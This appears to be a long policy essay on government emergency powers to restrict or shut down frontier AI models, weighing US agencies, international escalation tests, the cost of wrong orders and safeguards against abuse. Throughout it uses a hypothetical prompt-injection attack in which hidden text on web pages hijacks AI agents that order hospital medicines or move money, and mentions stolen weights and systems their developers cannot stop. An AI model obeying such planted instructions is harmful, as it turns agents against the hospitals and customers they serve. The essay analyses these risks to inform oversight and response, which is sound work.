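TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) warns that emergency restrictions would add another risk for organizations that rely on a hosted model for critical work. Switching to a backup or an earlier version, as the AI Kill Switch Act envisages, may not help, because an earlier version of A's model probably learned from similar data and B's model fails the same test.

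Restricting a model may be safer for a hospital than replacing it. Suppose A's agents order a hospital's medicines and look up prices online. The body could turn off web browsing and require a pharmacist to approve each order, while letting the agents continue to draft orders from the hospital's own records. If each approval took two minutes, 600 orders a day would take 20 hours of staff time. A large hospital might manage that for a few days, but not for the 45 days that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last.

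Exemptions, the other option, carry more risk. If every hospital may keep an unrestricted agent, attackers will concentrate on hospitals. An exemption should therefore apply to a particular task, expire after a day or two, and require somebody to watch the agent.

All of this depends on knowing which hospitals use A's model. Many will have bought it as part of another company's software, under a different name. Developers could ask their business customers to register essential uses in advance, and those customers could ask their own customers to do the same. The lists would be incomplete, but officials would at least know whom to call before signing an order.

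### What no order can do

No authority can recall weights that people have already downloaded, or restore safeguards that someone has removed from a copy. An order also won't stop a thief from using stolen weights. Cloud providers could search for the stolen file, though the thief can alter it slightly to avoid a match.

Governments can make such copies harder to use by cutting off the rented machines on which known attackers run the largest models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this is easier for a government when the computers are on its own territory. Smaller models run on hardware that people own, so the remaining defense is to strengthen the likely targets.

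Defenders usually have some time to prepare before open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed ones. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated this gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. During that time, developers can give defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with a preview of Mythos, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a comparable model. But many hospitals take longer than those few months to replace old software.

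The body also cannot order a repair that nobody has invented. It can only limit what the flawed model can do, for example by capping payments or allowing agents to read only approved websites. Some flaws may never have a complete repair, and then somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose agents open pages with hidden instructions 10,000 times a day. If a filter cuts the attack's success rate from 5% to 0.1%, hijackings fall from 500 a day to 10. Whether 10 is acceptable depends on what those agents can do, since far more hijackings are tolerable when agents book meetings than when they move money.

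### Planning, staff and rehearsals

Governments cannot prepare every power for every crisis. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing which to prepare through capability-based planning, a method from defense in which planners ask what they would need to be able to do across many scenarios, without first deciding which is most likely. They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, giving up to eight combinations. They then paired actions with targets to define 65 capabilities, such as containing models already in service.

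For each capability and scenario, the raters asked whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness, E, and its harmful side effects, X, from 1 to 3. A cautious government could then count the scenarios in which a capability applies and

E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2,

which means that it helps at least partly and does no severe damage. A government interested only in measures that change the outcome would require E = 3 instead.

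Under most such rules, getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest. When only decisive measures counted, containing deployed models qualified in 32% of scenarios and mobilizing institutions in 4%. Twelve of the 13 capabilities rated so far generally needed preparation. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do more.

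The research team assigned these ratings itself, and a full study would need many outside experts to judge 1,820 combinations, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The difference between coordination and containment is more believable because it matches the events of 2026. AISI ended its incident by shutting down machines, but the developers needed to hear from AISI before they could check their own models.

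All of these powers require staff who can use them at any hour. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and illness. A body that always wants a model specialist, a security engineer and a lawyer on duty therefore needs at least 13 people. Staff also need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the cloud provider that has failed or a network an attacker may be reading.

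Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers and operators of essential services file plans stating what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger those actions. A public authority would compare the plans, and drills and real incidents would be used to update the scenarios. Companies may resist because a written plan limits their freedom later, so Mengesha suggests they could put up money and lose it if they fail to act. Nobody has tried this for AI, but comparing plans takes little effort and could expose serious mistakes. Developer A might plan to move its hospital customers to developer B, while B plans to switch off its agents in the same emergency.

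Drills would reveal faults that are not apparent from the documents. Zhang and colleagues note that China's guidelines call for AI providers to prepare before an emergency and assess their own response afterwards. A useful exercise for A and B would start without notice on a Saturday night, use a harmless version of the hidden text, and record how long each company took to answer the telephone, run the test and disable web browsing.

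## Which body should hold the authority?

No American public body could yet both run such an exercise and give the orders in a real incident. The Commerce Department has staff who test advanced models, but its power to stop one rests on disputed export rules. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, deals with emergencies every day but cannot give orders to AI developers. The president has broad powers but depends on the agencies for technical advice. Congress would have to give whichever body it chose the authority or expertise it lacked.

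### What the body needs

The designated body needs legal power over developers and the suppliers they share, and enough technical skill to identify which function has to stop. Someone who can sign an order must be reachable at any hour. The body also needs access to every frontier developer, because one developer's records cannot show whether another has the same flaw. It should be hard for companies to influence and hard for politicians to use against a company they dislike. If an order turns out to be wrong, the public should know who gave it.

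Governments can meet some of these requirements much faster than others. Congress can grant legal power in one bill. Keeping three specialists on duty day and night would take 13 employees and cost only about $4 million a year, at $300,000 per employee.

Technical skill takes longer to build, and acquiring it can weaken a body's independence. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the government lacks the access, testing methods and specialists it would need to evaluate models. Getting these from developers is quickest, but a body that learns how to test from the companies it tests may also adopt their view of what is dangerous. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier companies, so government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

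| Candidate | Power to stop a model in December 2026 | Expertise | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Export controls, on a disputed legal basis | Testing advanced models | US developers, and foreign ones that depend on US technology |
| CISA | None over private developers | Defending networks | Civilian federal agencies, plus voluntary partners |
| President | Sanctions and defense-production laws, written for other purposes | Depends on the agencies | Anyone under US jurisdiction |
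| Council of agency heads | None | Each member's own staff | Depends on its members' powers |
| Independent safety agency | None, because it does not exist | It would have to hire | Whatever Congress grants |
| State emergency office | None specific to AI | Natural disasters | Companies operating in the state |
| EU's AI Office | The AI Act, through the European Commission | Evaluating general-purpose models | Companies that offer models in the EU |

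### The Commerce Department

Commerce has the best claim on technical grounds. Its testing center, CAISI, already works with rival AI developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement, so the Secretary could decide quickly.

The bill would also make Commerce the only federal route for restricting a model on these grounds. Under section 8(l) of the U.S. House of Representatives text, no federal agency or official, "including the President", could limit a developer's work on or use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except through an order under section 8. No other law would authorize such a limit unless it expressly referred to section 8. A limit imposed in violation of this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

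This clause rightly aims to keep A and B from receiving contradictory instructions from Commerce, Homeland Security and the Pentagon in a shared incident. Courts would probably take it seriously even against a president. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, partly because Congress had chosen other ways to deal with strikes. A president who ignored an explicit rule like section 8(l) would have a weaker case than Truman had.

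But officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. In June, Commerce justified its letter to Anthropic by saying it feared that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. It might still be able to send such a letter if the FRONTIER Act became law. The clause covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the stated reason was a pretext, but it would have to prove this while its model was offline.

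Oddly, the clause would also leave the government with more legal tools against smaller dangers than against catastrophic ones. It does not apply to a threat too small to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, so the president could still use sanctions law, export controls or any other applicable power against it.

The clause could also hinder CISA's work. If CISA told federal agencies to disconnect A's agents because of a catastrophic risk, A could object that this had the effect of limiting its deployment. Congress should exempt decisions the government makes as a customer. It should also reconcile the clause with the AI Kill Switch Act. If both bills passed without a cross-reference, Homeland Security might be unable to enforce an order based on catastrophic risk.

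Critics object that the office the FRONTIER Act would create in the Commerce Department would have neither money nor independence. The bill creates the office in one line of its definitions, which says that the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, whereas the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill sets aside no funds for the office and gives it no authority to pay technical experts above the usual government scale. Yet the Under Secretary would have to write the rules for developers' safety plans and for licensing the organizations that verify them within 180 days.

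FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that an earlier draft, from June, would have established CAISI by law and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Congress still has not formally authorized CAISI, and the FRONTIER Act does not mention it. Starting a second office beside it would waste time, since CAISI already employs some of the people the Under Secretary would need.

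Commerce's other main job is promoting American business, which is also a reason for caution. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A department that wants American models to sell abroad might hesitate to stop one. Commerce did not hesitate in June, though, and critics complained that it had acted too hastily and against only one company. Political pressure therefore seems at least as serious a risk as loyalty to the industry.

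### Homeland Security and CISA

CISA's strength is that it handles emergencies routinely. It runs an operations center around the clock and knows whom to call at power companies, hospitals and banks. The AI Kill Switch Act would use this experience by routing orders through CISA.

CISA knows much more about networks than about AI models. Its staff could quickly tell hospitals to disconnect A's agents, but would need help to judge whether B's model has the same flaw or whether A's repair works. Companies might also trust CISA less if it could shut them down. Many report attacks to it voluntarily, partly because it does not regulate them. If CISA could close a developer's service an hour after the developer reported an incident, the company's lawyers might tell its engineers to delay the report. A strict legal duty to report would reduce this problem.

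### The president

Only the president can direct every federal agency at once, including the military and the intelligence services. In an incident with a foreign attacker, this could prevent hours of argument over who is in charge. The president is also reachable at any time and answers to voters.

The objection to giving the president this authority is that a president may have friends and enemies among the developers. An order against one company and not its competitor would look political even if the technical reasons were good, and other developers might resist the next order. Giving the power to a cabinet secretary doesn't remove this danger, because the president can dismiss the secretary. But a named official would have to sign a written finding, and could refuse.

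### A council of agencies

A council modelled on the Financial Stability Oversight Council would bring together knowledge that no single department has. Treasury knows what banks can do without, Health and Human Services knows the hospitals, and Energy knows the grid. The council could settle who would do what before an incident happens.

It is badly suited to signing orders at night. The financial council has ten voting members. Suppose an AI council of the same size needed seven votes, and each member had a 60% chance of being reachable within an hour. If those chances are independent, the council could reach seven members only 38% of the time. One official with two deputies, any of whom may sign, could act with probability

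1 − 0.4³ = 0.936,

or about 94% of the time. A council would also spread the blame for a bad order over its members, so the public might find nobody to hold responsible.

### Can an agency still be independent?

An independent safety agency would have a single mission, its own budget and no products to promote. Anthropic proposed something close to this in June 2026. According to Khan, Anthropic wants a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, would have CAISI test models before release but not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This would be little use in an emergency, although better testing might prevent some emergencies.

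The main objection to a new agency is that it would take years to build. Recent events also cast doubt on how independent it would be.

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows the risk of relying on a body that is not established by statute. The Biden administration created the board in 2022 so that government and private experts could find the causes of major cyberattacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the board began investigating in late 2024 how Salt Typhoon, a group backed by China, hacked nine US telecommunications companies. The investigation was still under way in January 2025 when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, as reported in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In its memo, the department referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

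*DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), an essay by someone who had worked with two of these committees, called the dismissals purely political and predicted that the replacement members would tell the department what it wanted to hear. This is a critic's forecast, and the memo covered every committee, so the dismissals do not prove that anyone wanted to stop the Salt Typhoon investigation. They do show how little protection the board had. It existed under an executive order, had no power to subpoena witnesses, and lost all its members through one memo. By July 2026 the department had not brought it back. CAISI also lacks a law of its own and could end the same way.

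A law would make a body harder to close, but it would no longer protect the body's head from being dismissed at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The six-justice majority reasoned that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will, because otherwise the president cannot answer for what they do. The commission makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. An agency that could order A and B to switch off their models would exercise at least as much executive power, so Congress almost certainly could not protect its head from dismissal.

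The Federal Reserve is an exception that an AI agency could not easily share. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court let Governor Lisa Cook stay in office for now. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the country's tradition of protecting central banking from political interference. AI regulation has no such tradition. The ruling was also only interim, and the president may try to remove Cook again after giving her notice and a chance to respond.

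The *Slaughter* decision affects the choice between a commission and a single director. Congress often gives an independent agency several members from both parties so that no president can control it quickly. DLA Piper warns that dismissals may now leave such agencies with too few members to act. For an emergency body, having no one able to sign an order would be worse than political influence, so a single director with named deputies is safer.

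An official appointed by a secretary, like the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, is in practice little further from the president's reach than one the president appoints. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the Court did not decide whether presidents may directly remove officials whom agency leaders appoint. Even if they may not, a president who wants the Under Secretary removed can tell the Secretary to do it, and can replace a Secretary who refuses.

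### Aviation's separate investigator

Aviation protects independent judgement in a different way, by separating investigation from regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and can ground aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, publishes their causes and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. In a 1974 law, Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department, which contains the FAA, so that it could criticize the regulator as freely as it criticizes airlines.

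The Boeing 737 MAX shows why it matters whether the body with emergency powers also approved the product. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on the 11th and the EU on the 12th. The FAA, which had let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work, waited until the 13th. Six months later the NTSB criticized assumptions about pilots' reactions that the FAA had accepted when it approved the plane. The FAA could hardly have been a credible critic of its own decision.

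A separate AI investigator could likewise ask why Commerce had waited, or why its order to B was too broad. Engineers might also speak more openly to investigators who cannot fine their company. In Ortega's proposed incident regime, by contrast, one agency would contain the incident and then investigate its cause, so it would have to judge its own decisions. Separating the two roles does cause some delay. Unlike a crashed aircraft, a hijacked agent keeps working while investigators study it, so the body that gives the orders needs its own technical staff on the first day.

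An investigator may also be easier to protect from dismissal by the president after *Slaughter*. The Supreme Court left open the status of offices that hold no executive power, and cited a passage from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that treats gathering information as a job Congress can give to its own committees. An AI investigator that could only inquire and recommend would have a reasonable argument for protection, though a power to issue subpoenas might weaken it. The dissenting justices, however, listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates but does not regulate, among the agencies now exposed. President Trump dismissed a member of the NTSB in May 2025, but the board carried on because its duties are set by law, which a memo cannot cancel.

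### State offices and the EU's AI Office

California's Office of Emergency Services already receives developers' incident reports, and it manages the response to fires and earthquakes at any hour. The best argument for giving it the authority is that it could act when the federal government is unwilling or too divided to do so.

It has little experience with AI models, though, and developers usually run one service for the whole country. Developer A could receive one order from California and a different one from New York on the same night. A state is better placed to direct its own hospitals and agencies. Even the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let states regulate how businesses use AI and what state governments buy, so California could still tell its own agencies to disconnect A's AI agents. The exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so it wouldn't stop California from ordering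 a shutdown, but a court might find that such an order conflicted with a federal one.

The EU's AI Office is the only candidate that already works under a law written for AI models. It is less suited to the first night of an incident, because the European Commission must decide on each company separately. The Commission could close the European market to B's agents, but B's American customers would remain exposed unless B chose to apply the same restriction everywhere. The office must also promote European AI, so it has a conflict of interest much like Commerce's.

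### Dividing the work

In the United States, several bodies can share the work as long as only one makes the decision. CISA's operations center could receive A's call and pass the warning to other developers and to hospitals. CAISI could test whether B's model has the flaw. The Secretary of Commerce, or one of two named deputies, would then sign the order, and a separate investigator would later examine what everyone did. This arrangement would need a law and a budget for CAISI, and an exclusivity clause that still allows CISA's role. The weak point is the handover between two departments, so their staff would have to practice it together.

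Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also supports building on existing institutions, by making the national AI safety institutes, including CAISI in the US, trusted technical authorities with a formal role in crisis response. It adds that politicians would have to give the institutes stable funding and settle their rivalries with other agencies, neither of which Congress has done for CAISI.

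Oversight in Congress is also split among committees. The Great American AI Act was so broad that it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena, and its sponsors split it into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act would send copies of emergency orders to four committees, but not to the Homeland Security committees, which oversee CISA. A single committee on AI would make it clearer who should question the Secretary after a bad order. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against such a committee to protect their jurisdiction.

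### When should an incident become international?

Even a well-designed American body would see only part of an incident that crosses borders. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, include this partial view among the ways one country's authority can fall short. The country may also lack jurisdiction where somebody has to act, or the harm may spread faster than governments can coordinate. They propose a series of tests to determine whether to start an international response (escalation), only share information or offer help (an alert), or take no action.

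| Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; or a developer that cannot confirm it is able to correct or stop its system | Escalate |
| Pattern | A related incident with the same cause within about 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the kind of cause | Add the harm together, then continue |
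| Severity | Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) of 5 in any category of harm | Escalate |
| Harm across borders | Confirmed harm in at least two jurisdictions | Escalate |
| Spread across borders | Harm is still spreading to other countries | Escalate if containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible; otherwise alert |
| Permanent damage | A contained incident whose lasting effects other countries have to deal with | Escalate |
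| Near miss | A weakness that may exist in other developers' systems | Alert |

The first test is whether AI helped cause the incident. If it probably did, the assessment continues while investigators look for better evidence. The tests also cover military systems, though Gomez and colleagues accept that in practice governments would handle those through defense channels.

Gomez and colleagues tried the tests on ten documented incidents and variations of them, and compared the results with existing rules. They found that a rule that applies only after harm is confirmed comes too late for stolen weights, because the developer cannot see what the thief does with them. Judging incidents one at a time misses harm that builds up over many small cases. Legal terms such as "infringement of fundamental rights" are also hard to apply when officials have only hours.

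The attack on A would qualify for escalation as soon as customers in both the United States and Europe had confirmed losses, without anyone first having to decide whether $150 million was severe. If B's agents then obeyed the same text, officials would treat the two cases as one, because the same weakness had appeared independently in two models. The period for causes of this kind is about 90 days, since reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate. Only a central body that receives reports from every developer could reliably connect the cases.

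Some of the thresholds need more work. Read literally, the cross-border harm test requires escalating even a minor fault if it has hurt one customer in each of two countries. Large AI services have customers almost everywhere, so foreign officials would receive many calls about small matters and might start to ignore them. Requiring a minimum loss before escalation would help.

The trigger for a developer that cannot stop its system has a similar flaw. C can never stop the copies of its model that other people run, so any incident involving one of them would seem to require escalation. The framework's measure of permanent damage, *D*, has the same problem. It runs from 0 for fully reversible harm to 1 for completely irreversible harm, and if a developer cannot regain control, the framework sets *D* = 1 for both technical and societal recovery. But users could replace their copies of C's model,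 and banks could refund stolen money. Setting *D* at its worst plausible value is sensible in the first hours, but officials should be able to lower it once they know more.

The Irregular cases suggest that the time limits should run from when developers discover incidents, rather than from when the incidents happen. The four developers' break-ins had a common technical cause, for which the period is about 30 days, but they took place over several months from April. Some would have fallen outside that period if it ran from the events. Most of the developers learned of their cases within about a week of one another in late July, so counting from discovery would have connected them.

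### If A is American and C is Chinese

No international body could order both companies to act. If Congress had passed a suitable law, Washington could order A to disable web browsing and tell American cloud providers and download sites to remove C's model. Beijing could make C take down its weights and tell Chinese cloud companies to stop the copies they host. Both governments would have to ask the local government to act on copies in India or Brazil.

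Separate national orders could still contain much of the damage. China did not need American permission to ground the 737 MAX, an American aircraft, and it would not need permission to block A's agents within its borders. The two governments can act without a common authority, but they need to learn of the flaw at about the same time. If the Chinese government learns of it two days late, C's model stays available in the meantime and people keep making copies that nobody can recall.

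American officials would have a strong reason not to share the hidden text, since it is a working attack on American companies. Since 2021 China has also required companies to report flaws in their network products to the government within two days, so anything A told C might reach Beijing anyway if Chinese officials counted it as such a flaw. To reduce this risk, A and B could disable web browsing in the first hour, and Washington could send the text in the second, when it would no longer work against them. Washington could still tell Beijing immediately which function to switch off, without explaining why.

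Current plans for cooperation mostly leave China out. FedScoop reports that the draft Great American AI Act expressly excludes it from the act's coalitions on AI standards. Chatham House thinks rapid-response teams of technical experts are most feasible among allies, such as the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence partners. These teams could help B's customers in Britain or Japan but would have no influence over C.

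Chatham House recommends that rival governments set up emergency lines between their decision-makers, like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It also wants their technical experts to stay in contact, because experts can often work together when diplomats cannot. Its evidence comes from three crises: the financial crisis after 2007, when governments intervened forcefully; the WannaCry attack in 2017, which a network of specialists contained; and Covid-19, when governments improvised. WannaCry is the closest to a shared AI incident, but the specialists who contained it were not asking a rival government to withdraw one of its own companies' products.

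Chatham House also suggests drafting agreements before anyone needs them. The United States and its partners drafted an amendment on refrigerant gases years before countries adopted it at Kigali in 2016, which saved time. That agreement took effect over years, but governments would have only hours to stop an attack on AI agents. A draft for such attacks could be much more modest than a treaty. It would name two officials in each country who can be reached at night, set a common format for testing a model, and list a few temporary measures, such as disabling web browsing for 48 hours, that each government would consider as soon as the other called.

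## How can mistakes and abuse be limited?

Even well-prepared officials will sometimes make mistakes, such as stopping a safe model or leaving a dangerous one running because the evidence looked weak. Rules that prevent one of these errors tend to cause more of the other. Requiring proof before a shutdown, for example, protects safe models but also delays action when the danger is real. A government could also deliberately use an emergency power against a company it dislikes.

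### The price of each error

Suppose a flaw in developer A's agents might lead to a disaster that costs $50 billion. Stopping A's model completely would cost A and its customers $200 million and avert 40% of the loss, or $20 billion. Disabling only web browsing would cost $20 million and avert 30%, or $15 billion. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. If p is the probability of the disaster without any order, the narrow restriction is worth its cost when

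p × $15 billion > $20 million,

which means when p is above about 0.13%. The full stop averts another $5 billion for another $180 million, so it is the better choice only when

p × $5 billion > $180 million,

or when p is above 3.6%.

| Probability of disaster | Net benefit of disabling browsing | Net benefit of a full stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −$12.5 million | −$190 million | Do nothing |
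| 0.5% | $55 million | −$100 million | Disable browsing |
| 2% | $280 million | $200 million | Disable browsing |
| 10% | $1.48 billion | $1.8 billion | Full stop |

A full stop is better than doing nothing once p passes 1%. An official who considered only those two options would therefore close the whole service in many cases where disabling browsing would be better.

### Stopping A and B together

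Stopping two AI developers at once can do much more than twice the harm of stopping one. If only one stops, many of its customers can switch to the other, but if both stop, those customers may have no working substitute. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that rely on a model. This disruption is most likely when the backup stops at the same time.

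Suppose a full stop at both companies costs $1 billion and averts 70% of the $50 billion loss, while a narrow order disabling browsing at both costs $60 million and averts 60%. The narrow order is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%, but the full stop is better only if that chance is above about 19%. The second threshold depends on how much less the narrow order averts than the full stop. If attackers had a way around the narrow order, so that the full stop averted 90% and the narrow order still averted 60%, the full stop would be better from about 6%.

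A mistaken shutdown order does more harm when it covers every leading model. If officials stop one model because of a faulty test, hospitals can switch to another. If they stop all the leading models, hospitals lose their backups and security teams lose the tools they would use to find the mistake.

### Why is the probability so hard to know?

No attacker is known to have exploited a flaw shared by several developers' models, so officials have no record of how often such flaws end in disaster. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that alarms about such flaws lead to disaster less than 3.6% of the time, they would need about 82 similar alarms without a single disaster. By then the models would have changed, and officials could learn little about the new ones from the old alarms.

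Tests can show that an attack works on B's model, but not whether anyone will try it or how much damage it would do. The people who estimate the danger also have their own interests. A will prefer a low estimate, while its competitors will prefer a high one. An official may lean towards stopping a model because the public would blame them for a disaster but might hardly notice a needless pause.

Officials need only a rough figure. When only A has the flaw, disabling browsing is the best choice anywhere between 0.13% and 3.6%, a 27-fold range. They can start by disabling browsing and order a full stop if the evidence gets worse. This works badly only when the damage spreads too fast for a second decision.

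### Objections to emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to vague conditions for invoking emergency powers. It notes that many state emergency laws cover almost any man-made event that threatens life or property, and let governors suspend regulations and take over private property. It fears that officials will use such powers in response to public anxiety, before any emergency exists. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) similarly object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who decides to use an AI kill switch, what it stops and when a shutdown is justified.

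This criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which counts even a harmless loss of control as an incident. The best reply is that exact triggers miss new kinds of failure. California's SB 53, for example, did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face because most of its definitions of an incident required injury or death. A law could address both concerns by allowing short, narrow restrictions under a broad trigger and requiring much more specific evidence for a full stop.

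Political use is the more serious worry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a mandatory kill switch for communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He also sees problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears. An order to stop AI agents from making payments would be easier to defend in court than an order to stop a model from answering questions.

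If California or the federal government stopped an AI company that was friendly with the other, many people would suspect a political motive even if the evidence was sound. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the state's shutdown proposal, already accuses President Trump of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

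Officials can already abuse the powers they have. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without a new law. A statute with clear limits could leave less room for abuse if it replaced the older powers. The FRONTIER Act tries to replace them for catastrophic risks, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would add another power.

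Thierer also objects that a legal minimum creates "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies meet it and then stop competing to be safer. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reply that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems. Experience supports them, since OpenAI was free to exceed any standard in September 2026 and its automatic stop still failed. Thierer would be right about a rule that companies could satisfy with paperwork, so officials should test the shutdown switch in unannounced drills.

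The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* goes further and calls the switch a security hole. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let outsiders use the same access. The comparison is weak, because the bill would leave the switch with the developer, and any company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. A forged order is a more realistic danger. Someone posing as an official might call at 3 a.m. and persuade A to cut off the hospitals it serves. A's staff could prevent this by calling back on a number they already have, which takes a few minutes.

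Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects to blunt shutdowns. She expects careful buyers to split their work among several suppliers because of the Fable 5 case, and to hesitate to use the most capable American models in critical operations. She calls this a tax on productivity. Buyers of an essential service should have a second supplier anyway, since the first can fail even without a shutdown order. Maldonado is right that narrower remedies should normally come first, and she allows an exception for a credible risk of catastrophe. But officials and developers will disagree about which risks are credible, as they did in June.

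### What each safeguard costs in speed

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Delay before an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | Only for incidents defined by deaths or damage | A damage threshold, but applied to a forecast | Minutes if a test is ready, otherwise hours |
| Least restrictive measure | Action must be proportionate | Narrow orders allowed; unneeded parts must end | Up to an hour or so to find the faulty function |
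| Written reasons | Report to Congress after the order | Brief basis at first, full finding for a final order | About half an hour |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None |
| Fast review | Secretary within 5 days; court at any time in the first 60 | Hearing decision within 30 days; court only after a final order | None if the order stays in force meanwhile |
| Publication | Not required | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order | None |
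| Compensation | None | None | None |

An objective trigger should rest on a finding that somebody else can check. The Cato Institute suggests a technical body independent of the company involved. Requiring two laboratories to agree would prevent more false alarms but miss more real flaws. If each laboratory wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent, both will do so in 0.25%. But if each misses 10% of real flaws, requiring both to report a flaw would miss 19%. One positive test could therefore justify disabling browsing for a day, with a second required for a full stop. Officials would lose little time, because the second laboratory could test the model while browsing was disabled.

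The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary of Commerce to start with the mildest measure that would work, but it does require the Secretary to lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can ask for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days, which is a long wait for a company that has already repaired its model. California's proposal would require the least restrictive sufficient measure from the beginning, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could then spend hours debating which function to disable. To limit that delay, a law could give them one hour to find a narrow measure, then allow a broader order that they must narrow later.

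Putting the reasons for an order in writing is worth a half-hour delay in almost any incident. In June, however, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. One page could state which test the model failed, which function has to stop and why a milder step would not be enough. It should also name other developers whose models failed the same test and explain any difference in treatment, which would make it harder to single out one company without a reason.

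Expiry dates limit an emergency order without delaying it, and the experience of US states in the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that lawmakers should set them in advance. The Cato Institute recounts how Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislatures in Kentucky and Ohio passed limits of their own. These changes came after governors had used the powers, when opinions about the limits had become opinions about particular governors. They are good evidence that temporary powers can remain in force longer than people want, but they do not establish how long an order against an AI model should last, because a pandemic goes on for years and engineers may repair a flaw in days.

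The Cato Institute also wants a governor's declaration to lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days. This rule suits a general declaration better than an order against A, because legislators voting on one company's product would hear from all its competitors, and an order might lapse just because they were in recess. Congress could instead vote on long extensions of an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could keep renewing an order without any vote.

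Publishing an emergency order does not delay it, but the FRONTIER Act would never require Commerce to publish a provisional order that simply expires. Four congressional committees would receive a copy within three days of its issue. The public should learn at once that an order exists and which functions it affects. Details of the flaw can wait until most developers have repaired it.

Neither federal bill would compensate a developer that turned out not to have the flaw. Congress set a precedent for compensation ten days after the attacks of September 2001, when it approved $5 billion for airlines' losses, including those from the order that had grounded their planes. Promising similar compensation would make B more willing to obey quickly and would make officials consider the cost of a mistake, though fear of a large payout might also make them hesitate when the danger is real. A fund paid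 for by all frontier developers would reduce that fear. It should not compensate companies whose own negligence caused the incident.

### Should courts have to wait?

The FRONTIER Act would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse without issuing a final one, and never have to defend it in court. A company that earns $20 billion a year from the model would lose about $2.5 billion in that time. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so under these rules it could have ended without any judge examining the order.

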